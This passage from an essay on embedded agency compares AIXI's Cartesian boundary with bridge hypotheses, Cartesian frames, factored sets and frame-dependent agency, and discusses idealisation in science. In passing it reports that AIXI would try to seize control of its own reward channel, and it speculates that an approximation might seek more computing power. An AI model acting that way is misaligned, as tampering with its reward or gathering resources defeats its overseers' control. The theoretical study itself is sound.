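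Martin and colleagues' results about learning support part of Bensinger's case. Suppose an agent is unsure whether its environment has a 1% chance of ending in each cycle or is a safe version that is otherwise identical. After the agent survives 100 cycles, the weight it gives the dangerous version relative to the safe one has fallen to $0.99^{100}$, or 37%, of its original value. After 1,000 cycles, it has fallen to about 1/23,000. Only the agent's death would be evidence for the dangerous version, and the agent cannot learn from that. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying, given the actions it actually takes, tends to zero however dangerous the environment is.

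This does not apply to actions that AIXI avoids. In another of their examples, one action is always safe and the other is a jump off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so the weights do not change, and it keeps believing that a jump might kill it. The outcome in the lever example, too, depends entirely on AIXI's initial weights, and therefore on which of the two programs is actually longer.

One commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* thought that Bensinger had the program lengths the wrong way round. A program that prints normal percepts after the robot has smashed itself has to treat the robot's hardware as an exception to ordinary physics. Suppose the percepts are voltages at the socket where the camera's cable meets the circuit board. A program that simulates the room's physics will give no voltage there once the anvil has crushed the socket, and will print zeros from then on without any special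 instruction. The program with the continuing view is then the one that needs extra bits. If it needs twenty, the odds are reversed, and pulling the lever lowers the expected reward by almost 100.

Another commenter answered that every program AIXI gives significant weight already treats the robot's hardware as special, because it has to output that hardware's percepts. But a program that only identifies the hardware is still shorter than one that also makes up percepts for it after the crash.

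Bensinger concedes that an agent that has seen 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 will expect 2 and then zeros forever. But he doubts that a real robot's history would be so regular, and says the robot will have learned that every run of zeros ends. This is a good argument against programs that extend patterns in percepts, but much weaker against programs that simulate the room. AIXI's prior therefore seems less harmful than Bensinger claims when an accident would destroy the sensors, if a dead socket counts as a reward of 0. The third button is harder because it leaves the sensors working. The simplest programs have always fed AIXI's actions straight to the arm, and they predict nine more good presses.

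### An agent that sees its arm disobey

Hutter has always maintained that AIXI would not drop an anvil on its head. A commenter who had discussed the problem with him reported that Hutter thinks it will not matter in practice. AIXI would see its arm through its camera, as people see their hand holding a pen, and would form a model of its hardware. The commenter allowed that the part that produces and stores AIXI's actions, which the third button damages, might be an exception.

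Wyeth and Hutter disagreed for some time about whether experiments on AIXI's circuits could teach it that its thinking is physical. They then found they were using different definitions of what AIXI does after a history containing actions it would not have chosen. AIXI never produces such a history by itself, so its usual definition does not specify what it does after one. Such a history could arise if engineers held a magnet to the robot's circuit board. AIXI's calculation would give L, but the magnet would change this to R, and the arm would press the right button.

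If AIXI relies on its record of past actions, it finds R in the record and sees that the arm pressed right, so there is nothing to explain. Wyeth compares this agent to someone who takes over a video game from a foolish friend, whose mistakes reveal nothing about the rules. AIXI could instead ignore the record and recompute, from its percepts alone, what it would have done at each step. It would then get L, although the camera showed the arm pressing right. Programs in which the arm always carries out the chosen action predicted wrongly, so AIXI eliminates them and keeps those in which a magnet near the board can interfere with the arm.

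Wyeth proves a general result about the agent that recomputes its actions, which he calls $\pi_{\text{off}}$. Let $\mu$ be an environment, $f$ a rule that corrupts the agent's actions, and $\mu_f$ the environment one gets by treating the corruption as part of the world. Then

$$V_{\mu}^{\,f\circ\pi_{\text{off}}}=V_{\mu_f}^{\,\pi_{\text{AIXI}}}$$

The left side is the expected reward of the recomputing agent in $\mu$ when $f$ interferes with what it does. The right side is the expected reward of an undamaged AIXI in $\mu_f$. The two sides are equal because, for an agent that decides from percepts alone, a fault in its own circuits is equivalent to a fact about its surroundings. If a program can generate $\mu_f$, then $\mu_f$ is one of AIXI's hypotheses, and AIXI can learn about the interference as it learns about anything else.

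From here Wyeth argues less formally that AIXI would avoid the anvil. Engineers first tamper with the board in harmless ways, and AIXI works out the physics of the interference. It then sees a falling anvil as interference that never stops. In the same way, a few harmless currents through the board could teach AIXI to expect that the third button will make it lose control of the arm.

This comes close to meeting Bensinger's test, since AIXI would learn something like a concept of damage to itself from data. But the theorem concerns corrupted actions and assumes that the record of percepts is intact, so it does not cover a case Bensinger raises in the dialogue, in which AIXI tampers with its own memory and forgets doing so. The argument also requires a very good approximation of AIXI, already running on physical hardware. If a weak approximation later got more computing power, it would recompute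 its old actions, find them poor and perhaps count its earlier limitations as interference. That might give it a reason to seek still more computing power, but Wyeth has not been able to prove this. He adds that this version of AIXI learns about its place in the world only from disturbances to its own operation, and perhaps never from seeing that computers exist. He also expects that the version that relies on the record may eventually destroy itself.

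### Physical worlds and bridge hypotheses

Bensinger's alternative is to give each hypothesis two parts: a simple, lawful physical world, and a bridge hypothesis about which states of that world correspond to the agent's experiences. The agent could revise either part, whereas AIXI's bridge is fixed because its percepts are by definition whatever the program prints. One hypothesis about the room might consist of the laws of physics, an arrangement of particles, and the claim that the agent's percepts are the voltages at a particular socket. Once the anvil has fallen, that socket no longer exists, so the agent expects no more percepts, without any special symbol for death.

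Bridge hypotheses would also let an agent learn from what happens to others. Someone who has never taken a hallucinogen can study what it does to people and mice, and infer roughly what it would do to their own mind. Bensinger argues that AIXI can predict the behaviour of any brain it observes but cannot classify itself as the same kind of thing.

A commenter asked why two identical agents of AIXI's type could not learn to recognise each other using cameras and mirrors. Someone else replied that destroying one twin wouldn't end the other's percepts, so the survivor would learn nothing about death. The commenter then proposed a stronger version, in which several computable approximations of AIXI share a room and can read one another's percepts through cables, and somebody drops an anvil on one of them. The others would read garbage from the crushed machine and might conclude that anvils cause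 garbage and are best avoided. If the earlier argument about the socket is right, the agents only need to learn what anvils do to sockets and don't need to learn about death.

Bensinger describes his proposal as "still informal". Xia objects that it may have worse flaws than AIXI, which nobody can see yet because nobody has done the mathematics. Bensinger calls this a completely reasonable worry. The next year, in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Soares (2015) tried to specify what a solution would have to achieve. He notes that defining a prediction problem precisely requires a set of possible environments, a way to score predictions, and a weighting of the environments. In Solomonoff's problem, every Turing machine is a possible environment, a predictor loses points for giving low probability to what then happens, and shorter programs get more weight.

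Soares says none of these choices has been settled for an embedded agent. The possible environments should presumably be the ones that contain the agent's algorithm, but nobody has satisfactorily defined what it means for a Turing machine to contain an algorithm. Scoring is difficult because the agent can build new sensors or make its surroundings easier to predict, and the surroundings can alter the agent. Weighting by simplicity requires a set of possible realities that includes the real world even if current physics is wrong.

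A goal about the world raises a further problem. Soares imagines an agent whose task is to make diamond, which he defines as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Scoring this agent would require finding the atoms inside whatever program represents the world, and that program may use physics in which atoms are only an approximation.

Soares also explains why limiting the size of AIXI's hypotheses does not let the agent model an environment that contains it. AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI, considers only programs shorter than *l* bits that run for at most *t* steps per cycle. It has to run all of them, so it needs far more than *t* steps itself, or about a billion when *l* = 20 and *t* = 1,000. Any environment that contains AIXItl needs at least as many steps, so AIXItl gives zero probability to its own existence. Xia's partial answer is that a small program can express general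 facts about a larger one, just as a brain can think about a galaxy.

In 2015, the proposed replacement for AIXI was a set of questions. Kosoy's physicalist theory has since provided its own answer to one of them, which is to look for the places where a hypothetical world runs the agent's source code.

### Why people avoid anvils

Xia argues that if nothing can do better than AIXI, its blind spot is not much of a flaw. Bensinger answers that people do better, since they don't drop anvils on their own heads. He takes this as evidence that people are not mere approximations of Solomonoff's method, and that a better way of reasoning exists. By contrast, Hutter thinks Cartesian dualism would not lead AIXI to drop the anvil either, because people have historically believed in a soul separate from the body and mostly got along fine.

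Wyeth argues more broadly that evolution must have patched the problems of embeddedness in people, for example with pain, but apparently not very thoroughly, and people still discovered neuroscience. He adds that no major approach to machine learning seems ready to overcome the philosophical problems. He asks why small patches to AIXI shouldn't be expected to work around these problems if roboticists are expected to do so.

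People avoid deadly things for several reasons, and these support different sides of the debate. Pain protects people whatever they believe the mind is made of, and those born unable to feel it often injure themselves badly. Engineers could give AIXI a substitute by connecting damage sensors to its reward. But people also avoid carbon monoxide, which they cannot see or smell, because they have heard that it killed others. They must infer what will happen to their own bodies from what happened to other people's, and Bensinger denies that AIXI can do this. People who believe in souls make this inference too. One commenter pointed out that religious people wear helmets where heavy things might fall and go to hospital when they are ill.

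Human dualists are poor examples of Cartesian agents. They expected their bodies to fail as other bodies do, and they knew that wine or a blow to the head could change how they thought. They could also give up their dualism when they saw evidence against it, as some did, but AIXI can't because its dualism is built into its formula. So their survival is weak evidence that an agent restricted to AIXI's hypotheses would stay alive. Wyeth nearly concedes this when he suggests that conscious belief may be the wrong level for comparing people with AIXI.

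The comparison with language-model agents has a similar weakness. Developers do not teach the models about embeddedness as a separate subject, but the models learn from text written by people who are part of the world, and much of it describes computers that crash, lose data or get switched off. Bensinger complained about a prior that gives such possibilities too little weight before the agent has experienced them. The success of a system that has already read about them does little to answer that complaint.

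### Maximising without a function

Demski and Garrabrant give a reason for starting over that would hold even if AIXI always avoided anvils. AIXI picks its action with arg max, an operation that takes a function from actions to rewards and returns the action with the highest reward. But the engineer's description of the robot's room contains no such function.

Demski and Garrabrant write that nobody can currently say what optimisation is for an embedded agent without "major type errors", mistakes like multiplying a number by a sentence. One could try to rebuild the function from actions to outcomes by asking what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, but this question has no agreed answer for an agent that can prove what it will do.

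In Soares's Heating Up game, the reward depends on more than the agent's actions. An agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one prize, or it can crack the box open and take all ten, but cracking the box requires a very long computation. The box contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot. Two agents that find the same solution can therefore get different rewards, ten prizes or none, depending on how much heat they produce while computing it. No function from the agent's outputs to rewards can represent this game, so Hutter's framework cannot express it.

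Wyeth finds examples that depend on the heat an agent gives off far-fetched. He also proposes that an agent should select some of its computations as actions, which would deal with much of this example, because the long computation would then be an action with heat among its effects. The function would still leave out the heat from whatever does the selecting, though that might be small enough to ignore.

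On the general point, however, Wyeth agrees with Demski and Garrabrant. He writes that AIXI can't easily be patched here, because it is by definition the optimal policy for its beliefs, and nobody really knows how to talk about optimality for embedded agents. He still thinks the most promising way forward begins with variations on AIXI. They disagree about whether starting from a definition of optimality that depends on the boundary between agent and environment is a good way to find one that does not.

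Bensinger has a practical reason for not starting with Cartesian agents. He wants an AI that pursues goals in the world, and he thinks it can't easily have such goals if all its hypotheses are about its own percepts. He therefore expects a solution to this problem, "or some simple hack for it", to come early in any design. He also doubts that adding a new false belief to AIXI each time it misbehaves would ever produce a reliable agent. That objection applies to the simulated hell and the exaggerated punishments, but hardly to Wyeth's change of definition, which helps AIXI form more accurate beliefs about its own hardware. If the change works in practice, it might count as the simple hack that Bensinger allows for.

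### What this side expects to keep

These critics would all keep parts of AIXI. Bensinger calls it one of the most productive pieces of exploratory work in recent AI research, and his alternative still updates hypotheses on evidence. He would also keep Occam's razor but apply it to physical worlds and bridge hypotheses, much as Kosoy applies it to descriptions of the world.

MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* says that researchers can still learn something from AIXI about one part of realistic agency, which is approximately Bayesian updating over a good enough set of hypotheses. But embedded agents also have to solve other problems that a better approximation of AIXI would not help with, so the complaint is not that nobody can run AIXI.

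Solomonoff's formal statement of the prediction problem led to the universal prior and Kolmogorov complexity, which are useful far beyond that problem. Soares expects that an equally precise problem for embedded agents would lead to tools of its own. He leaves open whether Solomonoff's method could be adapted to solve it, perhaps in a version that can reason about computations too large for the agent to run. The tools might all be new, but researchers would develop them the same way, by stating exactly what success means and then describing an ideal agent that achieves it.

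Demski and Garrabrant likewise use AIXI as the standard for how well they want to understand embedded agents. The study of Cartesian agents therefore contributes more to the new start than the rejection of AIXI suggests. Soares finds his open questions by asking what would replace each of the choices that define Solomonoff's problem, so he could not have made his list without Solomonoff's answers. But he could also work backwards from a finished solution, because Solomonoff and Hutter had each first stated their problem by describing the ideal agent that solves it, and nobody had such an agent for the embedded case.

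## The view that the boundary is a choice of description

AIXI needs a function from actions to outcomes, but Demski and Garrabrant hold that the environment of an embedded agent is "not of type 'function'". In 2020, Garrabrant proposed a way to keep the function without treating it as a feature of the world. He starts from a set of possible worlds with no agent marked in them. A theorist can describe these worlds as the joint result of an agent's choice and an environment's state, then describe the same worlds with the boundary between agent and environment in a different place.

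### Cartesian frames

Garrabrant calls each of these descriptions a Cartesian frame. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, define a frame over a set of worlds *W* as a triple:

$$C=(A,E,\cdot),\qquad \cdot:A\times E\to W$$

*A* is the set of the agent's options, *E* is the set of states the environment could be in, and $a\cdot e$ is the world that results from option *a* and state *e*. When the sets are finite, a frame is a table with a row for each option, a column for each state and a world in each cell. An option can be a whole policy and a world can be a whole history, so the definition doesn't need time steps or input and output channels.

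Garrabrant (2020), in the slides for *Cartesian Frames*, uses the example of someone who may carry an umbrella on a day that may be rainy or sunny. There are four worlds: *ur* (umbrella, rain), *us* (umbrella, sun), *nr* (no umbrella, rain) and *ns* (no umbrella, sun). If the walker sees the weather before deciding, the frame is

$$\begin{array}{l|cc} & \text{rain} & \text{sun}\\ \hline \text{always carry it} & ur & us\\ \text{never carry it} & nr & ns\\ \text{carry it only in rain} & ur & ns\\ \text{carry it only in sun} & nr & us\end{array}$$

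A walker who has to decide the night before has only the top two rows.

A property of the world is a set of worlds, so rain is {*ur*, *nr*}. An agent can ensure a property if at least one row lies entirely inside the set, and can prevent it if at least one row lies entirely outside. An agent controls a property if it can both ensure and prevent it. Both walkers control whether they carry the umbrella. The walker who sees the weather also controls whether the umbrella matches it, because "carry it only in rain" guarantees a match and "carry it only in sun" guarantees a mismatch.

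An agent's available options also define what it can observe. An agent observes a property if, for any two of its options, it has an option that matches the first in worlds with the property and the second in worlds without it. The walker who decides the night before can't observe rain, because combining "always" in rain with "never" in sun requires the row *ur*, *ns*, which that walker doesn't have.

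### Redrawing the boundary

The same four worlds also allow frames with very different agents. If the agent is a bystander, it has only one option, and the environment settles both the weather and the umbrella. A theorist can also count the walker and the weather together as the agent, which leaves the environment only one possible state.

| The agent | Options | Can observe | Can control |
|---|---|---|---|
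| Walker who decides the night before | 2 | Nothing informative | Whether there is an umbrella |
| Walker who sees the weather | 4 | Whether it rains | Whether there is an umbrella; whether it matches the weather |
| Bystander | 1 | Everything | Nothing |
| Walker and weather together | 4 | Nothing informative | Everything |

The bystander trivially satisfies the definition of observing everything. It has only one option, so every rule of the form "do this if it rains and that if it doesn't" reduces to that option.

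An agent can't both observe and control a property, provided the environment has at least one possible state. Suppose an agent controls a property, and take any column of its table. In that column, one option produces a world with the property, and another produces a world without it. If the agent could also observe the property, it would have an option that copies the second when the property holds and the first when it doesn't. In the same column, that option would produce a world with the property exactly when it produced a world without it, which is impossible. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant takes this as a hint that time could be derived from frames, with the facts an agent observes coming before the facts it controls.

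Moving the boundary has a simple algebraic form. Suppose a team's two members have options *X* and *Y*, the rest of the world has states *Z*, and a function $f:X\times Y\times Z\to W$ gives the outcome. The team's frame has agent $X\times Y$ and environment $Z$, while the first member's frame has agent $X$ and environment $Y\times Z$. Both frames use the same *f* and differ only in the side on which *Y* appears. Garrabrant and colleagues call this change "externalizing" *Y*, and they call the member a subagent of the team. An agent that commits to fewer options is another kind of subagent. They prove that every subagent relation combines these two kinds, so a theorist can describe an assistant, the assistant's department and the whole company as overlapping agents, which is difficult to do in a model with one fixed boundary.

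Frames can also include worlds without the agent. Garrabrant adds a third column in which a meteor strikes before the walker is born, so every option leads to the same world, *m*. The walker no longer controls whether there is an umbrella, because no row guarantees one, but can still ensure there is one if no meteor strikes. AIXI's goal concerns only its percepts, but a goal defined on *W* could rank *m* against the other worlds.

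What an agent observes also depends on how much detail the worlds include. Suppose the worlds also record what happens in the walker's brain, and "carry it only in rain" leaves a different trace there from "always carry it". On a rainy day the two policies then lead to different worlds, so neither copies the other exactly, and the walker no longer observes rain under the definition. The walker observes rain again if a coarser description leaves out the trace. Similarly, the robot in the two-button room could have inputs in an ordinary description of the room but none in a description of every transistor.

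### What a frame does not supply

Garrabrant keeps the Cartesian ideas of free choice, control and observation. In each frame the agent is formally separate from its environment, as AIXI is. He drops the assumption that one boundary between agent and environment is part of the world itself, and he doesn't treat fixed channels or an agent that persists through time as basic. He intends frames to replace the model Hutter uses, and he regards that model as an approximation that works at some levels of description.

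But most of AIXI's formula has no counterpart in a frame. A frame has no probabilities for the columns, no rule for revising them and no measure of which worlds are better. Garrabrant and colleagues leave probability and utility for later, and expect utility to be easier to add. The framework describes what an agent could do but doesn't predict or recommend an action, so it has nothing comparable to AIXI's optimality or to a regret bound.

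It also lacks a rule for choosing between frames. The second circuit board behind the wall runs the robot's program and presses its own button whenever the robot does. If the agent is one board, a natural table has two rows and two columns, and the boards press different buttons in two of its four cells. If the agent is the program, the table has two rows and one column, and the boards always agree. Both tables satisfy the definition, so anyone who wants to know whether the robot should consider the cells where the boards disagree has to decide that before drawing the table.

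A more basic difficulty is that the table needs a world for every combination of option and state, including combinations that never occur. An engineer with a deterministic description of the room at noon has a world only for the press that will happen. Garrabrant has moved the function from AIXI's environment to the theorist's description, but he hasn't explained where it comes from.

### From frames to factored sets

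Garrabrant came to a similar conclusion. In AXRP episode 9 (2021), he said that his work on frames had left him unsatisfied because the function from $A\times E$ to $W$ "was itself derived, but not treated that way". He wanted to treat a function as a relation that happens to give one world for each pair in $A\times E$. He also wanted to explain why $A\times E$ is a product, meaning that one can imagine changing the agent's part without changing the environment's, and vice versa. That question led him to finite factored sets.

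A finite factored set is a finite set *S* with a list of questions about its elements, called factors, such that every combination of answers picks out exactly one element. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who summarised the theory in his newsletter, explains that it includes frames by treating "agent" and "environment" as two questions about the elements of $S=A\times E$ and using a separate function to map the elements to worlds. The four umbrella worlds have several factorisations. One asks whether there is an umbrella and whether it rains. Another asks whether there is an umbrella and whether that matches the weather. Either pair of answers identifies the world.

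Data can favour one of these factorisations. Suppose it rains on 30% of days, and a walker who decides the night before carries an umbrella on 60% of days, independently of the weather. Umbrella and weather then match on 46% of days (18% with both umbrella and rain, 28% with neither). Rain and matching occur together on 18% of days, but if they were independent, they would do so on only 0.30 × 0.46, or 13.8%. Umbrella and matching aren't independent either. Umbrella and rain are the only independent pair, which suggests that they are the basic questions and that matching is derived from them.

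The theory also orders questions in time. A question's history is the smallest set of factors that settles its answer, and one question comes before another if its history is a proper subset of the other's. Rain's history contains only rain, while matching's history contains both rain and umbrella, so rain comes before matching. Garrabrant proves that two questions' histories share no factors exactly when the questions are independent under every way of assigning probabilities to the factors. A version of the theorem covers independence conditional on a third question.

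This goes some way towards a rule for choosing descriptions, which frames lack. The *Introduction* deliberately leaves open whether carrying an umbrella or matching the weather is the more basic choice, but here we can tell from the data. Garrabrant described a similar example, with colours in place of umbrellas, as a proof of concept. But the test fails if either probability is exactly one half, and it needs records of many days. It also doesn't identify which factor is the agent, since the walker and the weather have the same role in a table of frequencies.

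Garrabrant introduced the theory of factored sets in the talk *Finite Factored Sets*, where he said his main strategy for making advanced AI safe was to develop a theory of embedded agents. Shah noted that nobody had yet applied factored sets to that problem, beyond a few examples of inferring causes from data. Garrabrant told AXRP that he hoped to transfer much of his work on frames to this theory, and that he was still learning to think in factored sets.

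### Whether agency itself depends on a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, argue more broadly that whether a system is an agent can only be measured relative to a reference frame. They start with an account from philosophy and biology in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. They argue that each condition depends on a choice the observer has to make.

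Niels Bohr gave the example of a stick that may count as part of the person holding it or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. Similarly, a learning program's boundary could enclose the whole neural network and the random number generator, or only the last few layers.

A bird is the source of its wingbeats in a way that a wall is not the source of its fall when a wrecking ball knocks it down. Zachary Kenton and colleagues developed a causal test for finding agents and acknowledged that its result depends on which variables the investigator includes in the causal model.

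A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees behaves as if that were its goal, and a rock behaves as if its goal were to roll downhill. A reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour. A further principle is needed to separate meaningful goals from trivial ones. One candidate is Kosoy's discount for goals that take many bits to describe, though the number of bits depends on the language used to describe the goal.

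A policy that responds differently to different inputs seems adaptive, but it is also a fixed rule that always gives the same response to the same input. An observer therefore has to decide which changes in behaviour count as adaptation.

Abel and colleagues conclude that agency is frame-dependent because it combines these conditions. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal definition of reference frames and a proof for later. Their frames contain more than Garrabrant's, which specify a boundary and a set of options but no standard for goals or adaptation.

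The premises seem right, but they don't fully support the conclusion. The premise about the source of action is only that two reasonable choices of variables sometimes give different answers. Other systems might count as agents under every reasonable choice. Abel and colleagues also call the choices arbitrary, though they leave open whether some principle, such as preferring the frame that predicts best, could justify one. If so, agency would still be relative to a frame, but the choice of frame would not be arbitrary.

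Abel and colleagues cite a result by Nan Jiang that the optimal policy in reinforcement learning can change with the boundary. Suppose a lamp in the robot's room turns red or green at random before each press, and its colour shows which button gives a reward of 1. The early layers of the robot's network discard colour, and the robot always presses left, for an average reward of 1/2 per press. If the boundary encloses the whole network, the best policy uses the colour and gets 1 per press, so the robot's regret, its shortfall from the best policy, is 1/2 per press. If the early layers belong to the environment, no policy can use the colour, and the robot's regret is zero. A regret bound therefore applies to a robot together with a particular boundary.

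### What each camp can take from this view

The Cartesian side can point out that AIXI fits into a frame. Its rows are policies, its columns are programs, and each cell contains the history that a policy and a program produce together. AIXI adds a weight for each column and a total reward for each cell, then picks the row with the highest weighted average. The calculation for the two buttons used such a table with two columns, one for each program. Any result about such a table applies wherever a theorist can draw one with the same structure, so the work is not wasted if the boundary is a choice of description. Wyeth's theorem about corrupted actions even concerns moving the boundary, since it counts a fault in the agent's circuits as part of the environment.

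This is a good reason to study Cartesian agents, but it doesn't show that a small change to AIXI will be enough. The weights are assigned to the columns, which change when the boundary moves. That dependence is Kosoy's problem of Cartesian privilege. Frames make this problem easier to state but don't solve it.

Those who want to replace the Cartesian assumption can reply that Garrabrant starts from the world and has to derive the agent from it. He has also found that he must derive more than the boundary, including the function and the product on which every Cartesian theorem about choice depends. On this view, AIXI assumes the part that most needs explaining. Kosoy's physicalist theory also starts from the world and, unlike frames, includes a way to find the agent in it.

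The reply is a stronger argument about the final theory than about what to study first. Garrabrant himself started with a Cartesian function. He examined its assumptions, then those of his own replacement for it, and so reached factored sets. His work also leaves out much of what an embedded agent needs. A theorist who draws the umbrella table can list every world in it, but the walker is inside one of those worlds and may be too small to represent even that one.

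## Whether a fixed boundary is as harmless a simplification as unlimited computing power

AIXI has unlimited computing power, so it never faces the walker's problem of being too small to represent its world. No real agent has such power, but few people in this dispute object to theorists assuming it. Yudkowsky, who wants to abandon the Cartesian boundary, has written a long defence of studying agents that no computer could run. Both sides accept models with false assumptions, but they disagree about which assumptions are safe.

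### Chess with unlimited computing power

Yudkowsky's defence, in *Unbounded analysis*, uses a mistake by Edgar Allan Poe. In an 1836 essay on the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, Poe argued correctly that a person was hiding inside it, but also that no machine could ever play chess. He reasoned that wheels and gears can do arithmetic because each step follows necessarily from the one before, whereas in chess no move follows necessarily from the last, since the opponent can choose any legal reply. The argument was entirely wrong, but Yudkowsky finds it amazingly sophisticated for its time because Poe had noticed the branching of possibilities that makes chess hard to compute.

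In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a program with enough computing power could play perfect chess. A game is drawn after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, so the tree of all possible games is finite. The program labels each final position a win, a draw or a loss, then works backwards. It gives each earlier position the best label among the positions that can follow if it is the program's turn, and the worst if it is the opponent's. AIXI's planning formula has the same structure, except that it averages over percepts where the chess program assumes the opponent's best reply.

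No real computer could search the whole tree, so Shannon also considered programs that look only some moves ahead and judge the resulting positions by counting pieces. Deep Blue did not beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997, 47 years after Shannon's paper, and by then researchers had found further basic ideas, such as a way to skip lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move. So a solution that needs unlimited computing power, which Yudkowsky calls an unbounded solution, may come decades before a practical one. But someone who lacks even an unbounded solution is confused about what work the program has to do. Poe was in this position because he lacked the idea of a search tree, and a faster machine would not have helped him find it.

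Yudkowsky adds that a complete specification makes arguments easier to settle. When critics pointed out that AIXI would try to seize control of its own reward channel, nobody could defend it by saying they had meant something else. But nobody can run the program, so some mistakes that a test would expose go unnoticed.

A theorist can also mistakenly believe they have an unbounded solution. Yudkowsky imagines a philosopher whose ideal chess program picks the move with the most "ideal goodness", which the philosopher represents by a symbol. A programmer could write code to display the board and read the moves, but would get stuck on computing goodness. Trying to write the program on a whiteboard would reveal the gap sooner.

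AIXI passes this test only if a fixed boundary separates the agent from its environment. When Yudkowsky wrote, nobody had a solution, even with unlimited computing power, for an agent that can take drugs or drop an anvil on its own head. One could add a term to AIXI's calculation for the expected value of everything that alters the agent's processing or destroys its hardware, but that term would be no better than "ideal goodness" unless someone explained how to compute it.

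### Which assumption causes AIXI's mistakes

Yudkowsky lists the Cartesian boundary separately from unlimited computing power, grouping it with other forms of "unrealism" such as perfect knowledge of the environment and a world that does not change while the agent thinks. He thinks unrealistic settings are often worth using for now, provided they keep the confusing part of the problem, so his method permits the study of Cartesian agents. Arbital puts its entry on Cartesian agents under the same heading as unbounded analysis.

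The chess example can't show whether it is safe to assume a fixed boundary, because a chess program is a Cartesian agent as far as the game is concerned. It affects the board only through its moves, and no position on the board can damage its processor, so Shannon's ideal program is unrealistic mainly in how much computing it needs.

In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger argues that AIXI's fixed boundary would be a problem even without unlimited computing power. He writes that Solomonoff's method fails as a foundation for AI "not because it's an uncomputable idealization, but because it's Cartesian". His example is AIXItl, the computable version of AIXI, which could fit inside a large enough universe. But AIXItl is still too big for its own hypothesis class, and its formula still assumes that it will choose its later actions using undamaged memories.

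This is good evidence that the boundary causes those mistakes, but it does not show that the boundary is a worse starting assumption than unlimited computing power, since any simplification causes some mistakes.

### When a simplification is safe

Philosophers of science call a deliberate distortion in a model an idealisation. In 1985 Ernan McMullin described "Galilean" idealisation, in which scientists simplify a problem to make it manageable and then gradually add the complications back. One of his examples was Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom, in which the electron obeys Newton's mechanics. Arnold Sommerfeld later added relativity and predicted finer details of hydrogen's spectrum. His results agree with Bohr's when the electron moves much more slowly than light. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, point out that Sommerfeld's model was idealised too, since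 it gave the proton no internal structure. To check an idealisation, scientists need a more realistic model but not a complete description of the world.

Michael Weisberg distinguishes two other kinds of idealisation in *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007). In minimalist idealisation, scientists model only the factors that matter most and don't plan to add the rest. In multiple-models idealisation, they keep several models that distort the same thing in different ways. Kosoy treats AIXI as a Galilean idealisation when she lists its defects and tries to remove them. Garrabrant's frames, which draw different boundaries in the same set of worlds, are closer to multiple models. The prediction that the final theory will extend AIXI requires the boundary to be a Galilean idealisation, because the theory would have to add back what AIXI leaves out.

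McMullin's account suggests asking whether scientists can relax a simplification in steps. In Bohr's model, the ratio of the electron's speed to the speed of light measures how far the simplification is from the truth.

Another question is whether the results change gradually as the simplification is relaxed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* credits Ronald Laymon with the condition that a system's behaviour must come closer to the ideal behaviour as the system comes closer to the ideal case. If this condition holds, scientists can apply conclusions about the ideal case to real ones. If the behaviour does not approach the ideal, physicists call the ideal case a singular limit.

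The remaining test is whether the phenomenon under study is still present after the simplification. Yudkowsky gives a version of this test when he warns against simplifying away the key part of a problem, and he says one sign of this mistake is a paper that is too easy to write. For the opposite mistake, the philosopher John Earman proposed the rule that an effect is not genuine if it disappears when the idealisations are removed.

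Two examples from physics illustrate the tests, though they are no evidence about agents. The period of a frictionless pendulum of length *L* is

$$T=2\pi\sqrt{\frac{L}{g}}\left(1+\frac{\theta^2}{16}+\cdots\right)$$

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and $\theta$ is the largest angle of the swing, in radians. The usual textbook model treats $\sin\theta$ as equal to $\theta$, which leaves only the 1 inside the brackets. The true period is about 0.8% longer at 20 degrees and about 0.2% longer at 10 degrees, so the error shrinks steadily with the swing. A clock built on the simple formula would lose about eleven minutes a day at 20 degrees. The simple model is no help to a clockmaker who wants to know why wide swings take longer, because in that model they don't.

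An idealisation can give a completely wrong answer to one question and still be worth keeping, as the theory of frictionless flow shows. In the eighteenth century Jean d'Alembert proved that a body moving steadily through an ideal frictionless fluid meets no drag. Real fluids do cause drag, and it does not disappear as their viscosity (internal friction) decreases. Over a wide range, a hundredfold reduction in viscosity hardly changes a sphere's drag coefficient. In 1904 Ludwig Prandtl explained that the fluid touching a body sticks to it, so friction matters in a thin layer next to the surface however low the viscosity is. This layer can break away and leave a wake, which causes most of the drag on a blunt body. The frictionless equations work well outside the layer and the wake, so Prandtl kept them in his theory. Wayne, in *Expanding the Scope of Explanatory Idealization*, argues more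 generally that even idealisations that are not "harmless" can help to explain things.

### Testing unlimited computing power

Theorists can relax the assumption of unlimited computing power in steps. A chess program can look fewer moves ahead, and AIXItl caps the length and running time of its programs.

Some results also change gradually. Suppose an approximation of AIXI estimates the expected total reward of each action to within $\varepsilon$. The action it picks is then at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than AIXI's choice, by AIXI's own calculation. In the example with two buttons, the expected totals were 9/5 and 6/5, so an approximation with errors below 3/10 will press the same button as AIXI. However, no program can work out in general how much computing a given accuracy requires, because such a program would make AIXI's weights computable.

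Limiting the hypothesis class is riskier, because the problem may become nonrealizable, and the usual guarantees then no longer hold. A Bayesian predictor still has a useful guarantee for prediction alone. If it gives a hypothesis of $\ell$ bits a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, it gives every sequence at least $2^{-\ell}$ times the probability that the hypothesis does. Its total loss, in bits of surprise, is therefore at most $\ell$ more than the hypothesis's, whether or not the hypothesis is true. This guarantee is less useful for an agent that chooses actions, because the agent never tests its beliefs about actions it doesn't take.

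Whether a simplification preserves the phenomenon being studied depends on the question. If we assume unlimited computing power, we can still study what makes a chess move good, but not which lines of play deserve attention when time is short. Yudkowsky's own example is an agent that wants to build a successor with the same goals. With unlimited computing power, the agent could simulate the successor exactly and check everything it would do. Yudkowsky rejects this solution because the agent would have to be larger than its successor, so each generation would be weaker than the last.

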